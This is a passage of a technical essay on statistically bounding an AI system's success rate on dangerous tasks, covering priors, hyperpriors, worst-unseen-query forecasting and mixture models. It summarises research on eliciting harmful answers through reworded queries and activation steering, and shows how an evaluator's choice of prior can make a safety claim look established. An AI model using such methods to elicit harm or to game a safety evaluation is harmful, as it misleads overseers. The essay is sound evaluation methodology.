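*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) drops the beta assumption and chooses, from all distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, the one that makes the counts most probable. The paper shows that when there are far more tasks than attempts per task, this method's error is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. It also notes that many different populations can fit the counts equally well. Applied to data set A, the method gives the zero-inflated fit described earlier, which has no tasks with rates above 0.29, so dropping the beta assumption has not produced an upper limit.

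### Bounds without a population distribution

An evaluator can bound the share of solvable tasks in a population without assuming how success rates are distributed, as long as the tested tasks are a random sample from it. Suppose the evaluator knew for certain that all 20 sampled tasks were unsolvable. If a share q of the population is solvable, the chance of drawing 20 unsolvable tasks is (1 − q)^20. This falls to 5% at q = 0.139, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the solvable share is 13.9%. At that share, another 20 randomly drawn tasks would have a 95% chance of including at least one solvable task.

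Ten failures don't prove that a task is unsolvable, so data set C supports a slightly weaker claim. A task with a success rate of 0.26 or more fails ten times in a row at most 4.9% of the time. Allowing for this, the 95% upper limit on the share of such tasks is 14.6%. Under the Beta(1, 19) distribution, the share is 0.3%. The two figures differ by a factor of about 45 because of the distribution's assumed shape.

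If the tested and untested tasks are exchangeable and no two success rates are equal, each task is equally likely to have the highest rate. With 20 tested and 20 untested tasks, there is a 50% chance that the highest rate belongs to an untested task. To reduce this chance to 5%, the evaluator would need 380 tested tasks for 20 untested ones, even if the evaluator knew every tested rate exactly. More attempts on the original 20 tasks cannot reduce the 50% chance.

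Random sampling is a strong assumption. Lee and colleagues cite a study which found that schools in federally funded education trials were mostly in large urban districts and close to the lead researcher. Evaluators of AI systems also tend to choose tasks they can build and score. If harder-to-build tasks have higher success rates, the figures of 13.9% and 14.6% are both too low.

### Forecasting the worst unseen query

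AI companies face a version of this problem with far more data. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies how likely an AI system is to give a harmful answer to the worst query it will receive after release. Queries take the place of tasks, and each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the harmful behaviour. The paper uses m test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among a larger set of n future queries.

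They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three shapes as the number of values grows. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, applies after they convert each probability p to a score ψ = −log(−log p). For high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score is then roughly a straight line:

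log P(score > ψ) ≈ a · ψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extends the line to the score that one query in n should exceed. Converting that score back to a probability gives the forecast, Q(n).

A beta population has this property near a rate of 1, where the slope a approaches −β. At lower rates the line curves. For Beta(1, 19), the slope is about −6 between rates of 0.1 and 0.2, about −9 between 0.2 and 0.3, and close to −19 only near 1. A straight line through rates between 0.1 and 0.2 would therefore give too high a forecast. In other populations the forecast could be too low, for instance if a few highly solvable tasks form a separate group that the test set missed.

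In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological questions. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Anthropic systems and their untuned versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, and they were too low in 34% of cases. A method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low in 72% of cases.

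These forecasts are not upper limits, because the highest of n independent queries would exceed Q(n) about 63% of the time even if the evaluator knew Q(n) exactly. A 95% bound would need Q(19.5n), the same adjustment as for untested tasks, plus an allowance for error in the fitted line. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates for future work. Their forecasts were too low in only 34% of cases, which suggests that the forecasts usually overestimated Q(n).

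Most of these results also rely on calculating the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the AI system's output probabilities. This gives a precise value even when the probability is tiny, but it is rarely possible for agentic tasks. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled 100 answers per query, or 500 when few queries had produced any harmful answers. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5. Data sets A, B and C could not support such a fit, because at most one task in each has an observed rate above zero, and a rate of zero has no finite score.

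The forecast also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but people trying to misuse a system may change their queries after seeing what works. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the same forecasting method to agents and notes that the forecast may still be too low after safety training that lowers every risk score by the same factor, because such training leaves the shape of the tail unchanged. The paper's remedy is to train the system so that its worst cases are easier to forecast.

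*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure elicitation probabilities directly with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeated attempts need. The method alters the internal activations of an AI system so that it gives harmful answers more often, samples from the altered version, and weights each answer by how much more or less likely it was under the original. With this method, 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the system's weights and an altered version that succeeds more often, which may be hard to create if the original fails because it lacks the ability rather than because it refuses.

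To forecast the worst unseen query, they use the product formula in its simplest form:

P(highest of n exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n

They set F to the observed share of test queries with a probability of at most τ and make no assumption about the tail. They present the problem in terms of extreme value theory but do not rely on its limiting distributions. They took 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, used a random 30% for testing, and predicted the worst case among the rest. The predictions closely matched the results at a range of thresholds.

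This method gives zero chance of exceeding the highest test probability, because F equals 1 there. But in a random 30/70 split, the highest of all 7,725 probabilities would fall in the larger part 70% of the time. Forecasting from one part to the other was also easier than forecasting new requests, because each request had 25 rewordings and nearly every request would appear in both parts.

A reworded version of a tested task may need to count as untested. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. Angell and colleagues tried 25 rewordings with the same meaning, and the worst had a 0.28 probability of getting a harmful answer. If success on dangerous tasks is as sensitive to wording, ten failures on one version bound the success rate for that version only, and every other version of the task counts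 as untested.

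## How the choice of prior moves the bound

The Beta(1, 19) population distribution used for the bounds above was arbitrary. The next table compares it with a flat distribution and a much more optimistic one. It shows the 95% bound on the highest success rate among the 20 tested tasks, before the AI system has made any attempts and after each data set.

| Population distribution | Before any attempts | Data set A | Data set B | Data set C |
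|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.997 | 0.567 | 0.437 | 0.419 |
| Beta(1, 19) | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.194 | 0.186 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.058 | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.053 |

The same 200 failures in data set C give a bound of 0.42 or 0.05, depending on the prior. The no-pooling limits, which need no prior, are 0.607, 0.394 and 0.259.

### Comparing the bound before and after the test

Under Beta(1, 99), data set C lowers the bound only from 0.058 to 0.053, so the low bound comes almost entirely from the prior. This prior is equivalent to a flat prior plus 98 failed attempts at every task, or 1,960 hypothetical attempts in total, compared with 200 real ones. An evaluator who reported only the 0.053 would give the impression that the test had established it.

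The bound can change little even when the results have a substantial effect. Under Beta(1, 19), the bound for data set A moves only from 0.270 to 0.250 because two opposite changes partly cancel. The failures make high rates less likely on nineteen tasks, and the three successes make them more likely on task T.

The flat prior gives a bound of 0.419 for data set C, well above the no-pooling limit of 0.259, even though a flat prior on one task gives almost the same limit as the Clopper–Pearson rule. The difference arises because twenty independent flat priors together imply that the highest of the twenty rates is 0.95 on average, with only a one in a million chance that it is below 0.5. Even after ten failures per task, the posterior gives a 53% chance that at least one task has a rate above 0.259. The no-pooling limit avoids the problem because it does not depend on an assumption about how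 many tasks might have high rates.

The counts provide some evidence about which of these priors is reasonable. The probability of 200 failures is about 15% under Beta(1, 99), 2 in 10,000 under Beta(1, 19) and less than 1 in 10^20 under Beta(1, 1). The optimistic prior fits data set A poorly, since it gives only a 1.1% chance that any of the twenty tasks would have three or more successes. However, all-failure data always fit best under the prior with the lowest expected success rates. Beta(1, 9999) would fit data set C even better, but that doesn't give an evaluator a reason to adopt it.

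With α and β fixed, none of these three priors lets the tasks inform each other. For that, the evaluator needs a hyperprior.

### Why failures alone can't show how alike the tasks are

Write μ for the population mean and c for the concentration. The probability that the AI system fails all ten attempts at a task is then

P(0) = ∏ (c(1 − μ) + j) / (c + j), for j = 0, 1, …, 9

When c is very large, every task has the rate μ and P(0) becomes (1 − μ)^10. When c is close to zero, the system always solves a share μ of the tasks and never solves the rest, so P(0) is 1 − μ. Raising P(0) to the 20th power and averaging over a uniform prior on μ gives the probability of data set C, which is 1/21 at the lowest concentrations and 1/201 at the highest.

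So 200 failures can favour one concentration over another by a factor of at most 9.6. Even this preference depends on the uniform prior for the mean μ, because more values of μ fit the results when the concentration is low.

The bound depends much more strongly on the concentration. The next table fixes c, keeps the uniform prior on the mean and updates it with data set C.

| Concentration | Bound for the 20 tested tasks | Bound for 20 untested tasks |
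|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| infinite | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Assuming a low concentration is cautious for untested tasks but not for tested ones. As c approaches zero, ten failures on a task prove that the system can never do it, so the bound for the tested tasks falls to zero. The next 20 tasks would still have a 49% chance of including one that the system always solves, so their bound is 1.

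With a uniform prior on the mean, the bound for the tested tasks is at most about 0.13 at every concentration c. Averaging over c can't raise the bound above its highest value, so the same maximum holds for any independent prior on c, however vague. This maximum is half the no-pooling limit, and an evaluator gets that reduction just by assuming that the tasks share a beta distribution with an unknown mean.

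### When there is no posterior

Some hyperpriors give no valid bound because the posterior is improper. Whether this happens depends on the two ends of the range of c and on how many tasks have mixed results (at least one success and one failure). Data sets A and B each have one such task, and data set C has none.

As c approaches zero, a mix of successes and failures on the same task becomes impossible, and each task with such a mix multiplies the likelihood by a factor roughly proportional to c. As c grows, the likelihood levels off at its nonzero value under complete pooling. The posterior is proper only if the hyperprior times the likelihood has a finite integral both near zero and as c goes to infinity.

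The textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* uses an improper hyperprior proportional to (α + β)^(−5/2) in its example on tumours in laboratory rats. *Rat tumor example*, a script that reanalyses the data, describes 71 experiments, 70 past and one current. *You won’t believe these stunning transformations* (2015), a blog post by the textbook's lead author, Andrew Gelman, discusses how he built the hyperprior. It is uniform on the population mean and on (α + β)^(−1/2), which is roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the task rates. The density of the concentration c = α + β is proportional to c^(−3/2). The exponent changes because many pairs of α and β have the same sum, which is easy to overlook. The Stan developers' baseball analysis puts the exponent −5/2 on c itself, which gives a different hyperprior.

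With one mixed task, the product behaves like c^(−1/2) near zero, so its integral there is finite. The rat-tumour hyperprior therefore works for data sets A and B. It fails for data set C, where the product still behaves like c^(−3/2) and its integral is infinite. The textbook's condition of one mixed task is correct. Tak and Morris argue in their 2015 version that the hyperprior needs two, but they mistakenly treat the integral of c^(−1/2) near zero as infinite.

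Other priors fail more often. The R package described in *Rgbp* (Tak, Kelly and Morris, 2016) uses a default prior that is flat on 1/c, which corresponds to a density of c^(−2). This prior needs two mixed tasks to give a proper posterior, so it fails on all three data sets. A density of 1/c fails whatever the results, because its integral is infinite at the upper end. Tak and Morris prove that when every task has only failures, no improper prior on the concentration gives a proper posterior. Even a proper prior on c gives an improper posterior for such data if the prior on the log-odds of the population mean is flat, because nothing then keeps the mean from falling toward zero.

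The software may not show any of this. Tak et al. (2017) warn that researchers can keep using simulated draws without knowing that the posterior does not exist. An evaluator should check the all-failure case (data set C) before the test, because it is the result a developer hopes for.

Tak and Morris (2017), in *Data-Dependent Posterior Propriety of a Bayesian Beta-Binomial-Logit Model*, suggest replacing an improper hyperprior with a proper one that behaves similarly. This guarantees a proper posterior but not a trustworthy bound. Suppose an evaluator analyses data set C with the rat-tumour hyperprior cut off below some small value of c. The lower the cut-off, the more the posterior concentrates just above it, where the AI system either always or never solves a given task. The bound for the tested tasks then approaches 0 and the bound for untested tasks approaches 1, so the evaluator's choice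 of cut-off would determine both.

### Four hyperpriors on the same counts

The next table compares the bounds on the highest tested rate under four hyperpriors. All are uniform on the population mean and differ only in the concentration.

| Hyperprior on the concentration c | Data set A | Data set C |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to c^(−3/2) (rat tumours) | 0.54 | no posterior |
| Proportional to 1/(1 + c)² | 0.51 | 0.09 |
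| Proportional to c^(−5/2), for c above 1 (baseball) | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| α and β each exponential with mean 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The first three priors give similar bounds on data set A, not far below the no-pooling limit of 0.607, because three successes on one task are fairly strong evidence that the tasks differ. For a task with a single attempt, the second prior, which Tak and Morris trace to earlier papers, makes every weight between 0 and 1 on the task's own record equally likely.

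The last row comes from *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which gives α and β independent exponential priors with λ = 1/10,000 to allow a wide range of "plausible prior success and failure counts". The paper adds that a stricter prior could increase shrinkage, which suggests that its authors expected this one to cause little shrinkage.

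Here λ is the rate of the exponential distribution, so α and β each have a mean of 10,000. The concentration has a mean of 20,000 and a 99.5% probability of exceeding 1,000. At a population mean of 0.5 and a concentration of 20,000, the standard deviation of the task rates is about a third of a percentage point. The prior is uniform over the average success rate, but it puts almost all its probability on the tasks having nearly the same rate.

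With ten attempts per task, a concentration of 20,000 gives a task's own record a weight of 0.05%, and task T's estimate in data set A falls from 0.30 to about 0.02. The counts in data set A favour a low concentration by a factor of about 110 at the best fit, but that is far too little to overcome the prior probability of a concentration below 32, which is only 5 in a million.

The same hyperprior may do no harm in its original setting. If every task has thousands of test items and the accuracies clearly differ, the data can override the prior, as they did in the HiBayES example. *The prior can often only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) makes the general argument. A default prior copied from a benchmark with 10,000 items per task to one with ten attempts per task will have much more influence on the estimates.

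The benchmark study also has a simulated example in which the prior determines the conclusion. Two systems answer questions on three tasks, and the second is slightly better on one of them. Resampling the results gives a 95% interval for the difference in average accuracy that includes zero. The Bayesian analysis gives an interval from −0.021 to −0.003, which correctly favours the second system. But its priors have a concentration of about 4,000 and are centred, for every task, on 50% for the first system and 52.5% for the second. Before the systems answer any questions, the interval for the difference runs from about −0.04 to −0.01. The before-and-after comparison would have shown that the conclusion came from the prior.

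### Priors on the spread of the log-odds

In the logit-normal model, the analyst needs a prior on σ, the standard deviation of the tasks' log-odds. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, studies this choice for normally distributed data. He recommends a uniform prior on σ as the starting point when there are at least about five groups. For fewer groups he suggests a half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero and has a long tail:

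density ∝ 1 / (σ² + A²), for σ > 0

The half-Cauchy prior's scale A is also its median. In *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter*, Polson and Scott (2011) argue for this prior as a default wherever the analyst needs a proper one.

Gelman warns mainly against an inverse-gamma prior on σ² with both parameters set to a small number such as 0.001, which many analysts had used because it looked uninformative. In an example with eight schools, this prior had a sharp peak near zero and lowered the estimated spread. The data could not correct this, because results from a hierarchical model never rule out a spread of zero. Making the parameters smaller doesn't help, since the posterior has no proper limit as they approach zero.

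Gelman's rule about the uniform prior doesn't carry over to these success counts, even though twenty tasks are more than enough to satisfy it. As σ grows, nearly all tasks end up with rates close to 0 or 1, about half of each. The probability that all twenty tasks are near 0 levels off at about one in a million instead of approaching zero, so a uniform prior over all positive values of σ gives data set C an improper posterior. One task with both successes and failures makes the likelihood fall like 1/σ, which is still too slow, so data sets A and B have the same problem. An evaluator with few successes needs a proper prior on σ no matter how many tasks there are.

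The shape and scale of that prior then matter a great deal. Suppose the median task has a success rate of 1%. With σ = 0.2, the 95% bound on the highest rate among 20 untested tasks is 0.017. With σ = 1 it is 0.14, and with σ = 2.5 it is 0.92. Three possible priors give these values very different chances:

| Prior on σ | Chance that σ is above 1 | Chance that σ is above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | practically zero | practically zero |
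| Half-normal, scale 1 | 32% | 1.2% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 50% | 24% |

The first prior comes from the HiBayES example with two domains. The half-Cauchy prior puts much more probability on wide differences between tasks, but the population at any given σ still has normal tails on the log-odds scale. Using a heavy-tailed population is a separate change to the model.

Gelman worries that flat priors can make the estimated spread too large and so produce too little shrinkage. In the 2015 blog post he still accepts this in some settings, such as those where the separate, unpooled estimates are the natural starting point. Bounding the highest rate among tested tasks is such a setting, because an evaluator can usually fall back on the no-pooling limit and would rather err toward it.

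### The best of 100 candidates and a cap on the concentration

*The Resolution Hypothesis* reports how an estimated maximum changes with the prior in a real experiment. An AI system wrote 100 "skills" (written instructions for an agent) after studying its attempts at ten training tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The agent then tried ten other tasks 16 times with each skill, for 16,000 runs in total. The maximum here is over the 100 skills instead of over tasks. For each test task, the researchers fitted a beta distribution to the skills' success rates and estimated the expected rate of the best skill.

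The concentration was fitted by the method of moments and capped at 100 to keep it finite. The same cap would raise task T's estimate in data set B from 0.005 to 0.014.

With a two-hour limit per run, a randomly chosen skill had a success rate of 49.2%, averaged over the ten tasks. The best of 100 skills, chosen separately for each task, had an expected rate of 61.8%. But the cap on the concentration creates part of this gain. Even at a concentration of 100, a population with a mean of 50% has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the best of 100 draws from it would be about 12 points above the mean.

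As a control, the researchers therefore simulated 1,000 sets of results for each task in which all 100 skills had the same true success rate, and applied the same estimator. The control reached 58.4%. So about 9 of the 12.5 points would have appeared even if all the skills were equally good, and only 3.4 points indicate real differences.

This excess depends on the cap:

| Cap on the concentration | Excess of the best skill over the control |
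|---|---|
| 30 | 2.20 points |
| 100 | 3.41 points |
| 300 | 4.75 points |
| none | 6.42 points |

A low cap builds differences between skills into the model even when the simulated skills are identical, which inflates the control. At a cap of 30, the control rose to 64.3%, and the uncertainty bands of the two curves overlapped. The conclusion that some skills are better than others held clearly at caps of 100 and above, but the advantage nearly doubled between a cap of 100 and no cap.

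Which cap is cautious depends on the claim. For the claim that some skills are really better, it is the cap that gives the smallest excess. For an upper bound on the best skill, the estimate itself matters, and it was higher at a cap of 30 (about 66.5%) than at 100. Neither estimate is an upper bound, and the intervals around them treat the fitted population as known.

### What a sensitivity report should contain

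An evaluator who publishes a pooled bound should first describe the prior in terms of success rates, because most readers learn little from "Exponential with λ = 1/10,000". Stating the weight that the prior gives to ten attempts, and the chance it gives that at least one of 20 tasks has a rate above 0.5, would have exposed the problem immediately. The evaluator should also report the bound before any results alongside the bound after them.

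The report should then repeat the calculation under several defensible hyperpriors, including at least one that allows tasks to differ widely. It should do this separately for tested and untested tasks, because the cautious choice for one can be the optimistic choice for the other. The no-pooling limit shows how much of the reduction comes from pooling itself. For a result like data set C, the report also needs to confirm that each posterior is proper.

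An evaluator can also work backwards from the claim. Suppose a safety case needs the highest tested rate to be below 0.1 and the evaluator has data set C. Among priors of the form Beta(1, b), only those with b of at least 47 support this claim. With b = 47, the bound is already 0.12 before the test. It is easier for a reader to judge whether that much prior confidence is justified than whether 47 is a sensible parameter.

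The evaluator should choose the priors before seeing the counts. The bounds for data set C range from 0.02 to 0.42, so an evaluator who chose afterwards could easily pick priors that fit the claim.

### Taking the worst case over priors

Engineers who assess safety-critical software often face the same situation, a long record of tests with no failures. One of their methods, conservative Bayesian inference, does not require a full prior. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the least favourable answer among all priors consistent with those beliefs. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of being 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001.

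Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for the common claim that software will handle the next m demands without failing. The assessor divides the range of failure probabilities into intervals and gives each a prior probability. The worst-case prior then puts each interval's probability on a single point. This is the least favourable prior consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs, though nobody would literally believe in it. As the assessor specifies more and narrower intervals, the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian analysis.

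The idea also gives a bound on the highest task rate. Suppose the evaluator has a prior confidence θ that no task in the set has a success rate above 0.001, and commits to nothing else. For the claim that the highest rate is at most b, the worst case has two parts. With probability θ, every task has a rate of exactly 0.001, which makes the observed failures as unlikely as that belief allows. Otherwise, one task has a rate just above b and the system can never do the others. After data set C, the probability that the claim is false is at most

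(1 − θ)(1 − b)^10 / [(1 − θ)(1 − b)^10 + θ · 0.999^200]

Setting this to 5% gives the bound:

| Prior confidence that no task has a rate above 0.001 | Worst-case 95% bound |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.27 |
| 80% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.09 |

These bounds require no assumptions about the shape of the population or how similar the tasks are. With 50% confidence, the bound is slightly higher than the no-pooling limit of 0.259, so the evaluator gains nothing. With 90% confidence, it matches the bound from one of the hyperpriors above, but here the reader can see which belief produces it. The evaluator still has to support that belief with evidence from outside the test.

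Under the worst-case prior, adding tasks with no successes can raise the bound. At the same 90% confidence, the bound is 0.073 for a single task with ten failures and 0.09 for twenty tasks with no successes. The nineteen extra tasks don't lower the bound because the worst-case prior allows them to be impossible whenever one task is dangerous. Their failures also count slightly against the belief that every rate is at most 0.001, because the worst case under that belief puts every rate at exactly 0.001.

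A worst-case prior is the worst case only for the claim it was derived for. In the earlier single-task example, the evaluator has 90% confidence that the success rate is below 0.001. For the claim that the next ten attempts will also fail, Salako and Muhammad's formula puts the remaining 10% of the prior at a success rate of 0.07 and gives the claim a probability of at least 96%. If the evaluator reused that prior for the claim that the rate is below 0.1, the claim would look certain, because the prior allows no rate above 0.07. The correct worst-case prior for this second claim leaves a 3.8% chance that the rate is above 0.1. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that this kind of mistake always leads to unjustified optimism.

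Salako and Muhammad distinguish this conservative approach, in which analysts check only whether the worst answer is still acceptable, from robust Bayesian analysis, in which they report the range of answers across a set of priors and take a wide range as a sign that the prior matters too much. Both approaches can leave other assumptions unchanged. The worst case over priors here still assumes independent attempts, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the conservative results significantly.

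## Models and checks that let an exceptional task stand apart

Instead of assuming the worst about the prior, an evaluator can keep pooling but shrink a task's estimate less when its results look different from the rest. There are several ways to do this, but each requires the evaluator to choose a setting and responds only to successes the AI system has already had.

### Capping how far an estimate can move

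Efron and Morris proposed limited translation in 1971 and 1972. It shrinks estimates as usual but sets a maximum distance that any estimate can move. Suppose that each measurement x has a chance variance of 1, and that the true values are normally distributed around zero with variance A. Ordinary shrinkage moves x toward zero by x/(A + 1), so the furthest measurements move most. Koenker and Gu write the capped rule as

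estimate = x · A/(A + 1), if |x| ≤ k(A + 1)

estimate = x − k for larger positive x, and x + k for larger negative x

The cap k limits how much shrinkage can worsen the estimate of an exceptional quantity. The estimate's expected squared error is at most 1 + k², compared with 1 for no shrinkage. Under ordinary shrinkage, the error has no upper limit.

The cap slightly raises the average error when nothing is exceptional. Ghosh and colleagues show that if the population is normal, as assumed, the expected error is a weighted average of the errors with and without shrinkage, and the cap determines the weights. An analyst willing to give up 10% of the benefit of shrinkage can apply the cap to measurements more than 1.18 standard deviations from the average. In the batting data, this raises Roberto Clemente's estimate from 0.290 to 0.327, much closer to his later average of 0.346.

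But the cap limits upward movements as well as downward ones. Thurman Munson's shrunk estimate was already too low at 0.245, and the cap lowers it to 0.239. An evaluator who wants to bound the highest task rate should cap only downward movements, because raising a never-solved task's estimate above zero is cautious.

These formulas assume normal data, but an evaluator could directly cap how far shrinkage moves a success rate. The Beta(1, 19) population used earlier lowers the estimate for task T from 0.30 to 0.133 in data set A, and from 0.10 to 0.067 in data set B. A cap of 0.05 would limit the first drop, giving an estimate of 0.25, and leave the second estimate at 0.067, because it moves by only 0.033.

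Limited translation gives an estimate but no posterior, so it doesn't provide an upper limit. Koenker and Gu also study a smoother version that does correspond to a prior. This prior keeps a share 1 − ε of the original population and gives the remaining ε the least favourable shape. In their simulations with a normal population, the average squared error was 1.00 without shrinkage and 0.50 with the ideal amount. With the modified prior it was 0.53 for ε = 0.05 and 0.68 for ε = 0.4, so a small amount of protection added little error. The increases were larger when the true values were all either −2 or 2, with the error rising from 0.27 to 0.31 and 0.58 for the same two settings.

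### Populations with heavy tails

A heavy-tailed population distribution protects exceptional tasks from heavy shrinkage without an explicit cap. The pull on an estimate depends on how steeply the logarithm of the population density falls at that point. Under a normal distribution, the slope steepens with distance, so the pull keeps growing. Under a double exponential distribution, the slope is constant, so the pull stays the same, much as in limited translation. Under a Cauchy distribution, the slope eventually flattens toward zero, so the estimate for a task far from the others stays close to its observed result.

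Pericchi and Perez compared these distributions on the batting data, matching their quartiles so that they differed mainly in the tails. They also fitted versions that estimate the centre and scale of the population in a full Bayesian analysis. The table shows their results, with errors for all 18 players.

| Population distribution | Estimate for Clemente | Mean squared error (× 1,000) | 80% interval includes 0.346 |
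|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.290 | 1.196 | no |
| Double exponential | 0.304 | 1.187 | no |
| Cauchy | 0.314 | 1.137 | yes |
| Normal, full Bayes | 0.282 | 1.198 | no |
| Cauchy, full Bayes, prior on the scale | 0.291 | 1.108 | yes |
| Cauchy, full Bayes, prior on the squared scale | 0.309 | 1.117 | yes |

The Cauchy distribution reduced the error by 5% compared with the normal, and the full Bayesian versions reduced it by 7%. Pericchi and Perez conclude that robust priors help the exceptional player and improve predictions overall. In the simple Cauchy version, however, the overall gain comes entirely from Clemente. The total squared error for the other 17 players rose, mostly because Munson's estimate fell to 0.238 and Jay Johnstone's rose to 0.282, although Johnstone finished at 0.222.

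The version with the lowest total error gives Clemente an estimate of 0.291, almost the same as the original normal analysis. Putting the prior on the squared scale raises the estimate to 0.309, so the hyperprior matters nearly as much as the tail. The intervals are weaker evidence than the errors because they concern only one player, whom Efron and Morris picked for being exceptional. Even a correct 80% interval also misses one time in five.

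Standard model selection would not have led an analyst to choose the heavier tails. Pericchi and Perez calculated WAIC and a leave-one-out score, and both favoured the normal population, but by much less than their standard errors. Like the cross-validation in the biology trial, these scores measure average accuracy.

The log-odds scale is the natural place to give success rates a heavy tail. The next table compares the earlier logit-normal population (centre −5, standard deviation 1.33) with a Cauchy distribution that has the same quartiles. Both are fixed in advance.

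| | Logit-normal | Cauchy on the log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for task T, data set A | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Estimate for task T, data set B | 0.034 | 0.043 |
| Estimate for a task with no successes | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 95% bound for the 20 tested tasks, data set C | 0.115 | 0.145 |
| Chance that one of 20 untested tasks has a rate above 0.5 | 0.2% | 69% |

With three successes, the estimate for task T rises back to most of its observed rate. With one success it recovers very little, since a system can easily solve a task with a low success rate once by luck. The estimate for a never-solved task falls slightly, because the Cauchy distribution is also more concentrated around its centre.

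The last row shows the drawback of a Cauchy distribution. With these quartiles, it puts 5.6% of all tasks above a success rate of 0.5, and the 95% bound for 20 untested tasks is practically 1. An evaluator could choose a distribution with tails between the two, such as a t distribution, but twenty tasks provide almost no evidence about which tail is right.

### Giving each task a chance of not belonging

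A mixture model explicitly allows for exceptions. Cancer researchers use such models in basket trials, which test one drug on several types of tumour, usually because they share a mutation. Each tumour type forms a group, or basket, that may have only a few patients.

Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed the exchangeability–nonexchangeability (EXNEX) model for such trials in 2016. If θ_k is the log-odds of a response in group k, then

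with probability π_k: θ_k ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

with probability 1 − π_k: θ_k ~ Normal(m_k, ν_k)

The groups share μ and σ, which the model estimates from the data. The analyst sets m_k and ν_k in advance, so the other groups' results don't affect the estimate for a group drawn from the second line. The data update the probability that each group belongs to the shared population, and the final estimate averages over both possibilities.

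Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, simulated trials with five groups of 13 patients. They counted a response rate of 15% as inactive and set 45% as the target. They calibrated each method to give 10% false positives when the drug worked in no group, then simulated trials in which the drug worked in one group. The ordinary hierarchical model wrongly declared the drug effective in an inactive group 16.9% of the time, because the responding group raised the estimates for the others. The rate for EXNEX was 11.8%. With four responding groups and one inactive group, the rates rose to 42.1% for the ordinary model and 16.1% for EXNEX.

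Those errors matter most to a drug regulator. For an inability claim, missing the one group that responds is more dangerous. In simulations where a single group had a response rate of 35%, the hierarchical model detected that group less often than separate analyses did, even though it produced more false positives.

Wojciekowski (2022), in *Reproducing Parts of Neuenschwander et al. (2016)*, reran some of the original simulations, including a case close to data set A. Two groups had 20 patients and two had 10, with a true response rate of 10% in every group except one of the smaller ones, where it was 50%. With EXNEX, 95% of simulated trials ended in a decision to go ahead with the drug in the responding group, where the average estimate was 0.467. The same decision was reached for the other small group in 15% of trials, up from 8% when no group responded. When both small groups had a true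 rate of 30%, each was missed in almost a third of trials.

Daniells and colleagues criticise the common choice of π_k = 0.5 for every group, because the data then have too little effect on the probability of sharing. Their modified version first removes any group whose observed rate differs from every other group's by more than a cut-off, and analyses it alone. It then sets π_k for the remaining groups according to how similar their results are. With a cut-off of zero, the method kept false positives close to 10% and detected the single group with a 45% response rate in 88% of trials. That cut-off would remove task T from the pool in data sets A and B, but would remove nothing in data set C, where all the tasks have identical results.

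A beta version of the mixture shows how the chosen probability that a task stands apart affects the bounds. Each task's success rate comes from Beta(1, 19) unless the task stands apart, in which case its rate has a flat prior. This adds a group of possibly solvable tasks, whereas zero inflation adds a group of impossible ones. Three successes in ten attempts have a probability of 9.1% under the flat prior and 2.4% under Beta(1, 19), so they multiply the odds that task T stands apart by 3.8. One success in ten has a probability of 9.1% under the flat prior and 23% under Beta(1, 19), so it lowers the odds.

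The table gives the resulting 95% bounds on the highest rate among the 20 tested tasks.

| Prior chance that a task stands apart | Chance for task T after data set A | Data set A | Data set B | Data set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.194 | 0.186 |
| 5% | 17% | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 79% | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| No-pooling limit, for comparison | | 0.607 | 0.394 | 0.259 |

A 5% chance raises the bound a lot in data set A and very little in the other two. At 50%, the bound for data set C exceeds the no-pooling limit, as it did with flat priors alone. For 20 untested tasks, even the 5% chance raises the bound from 0.270 to 0.95. The evaluator has to justify that percentage from other knowledge, because one unusual task in twenty is too little evidence to estimate it.

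### Predicting a task from the others

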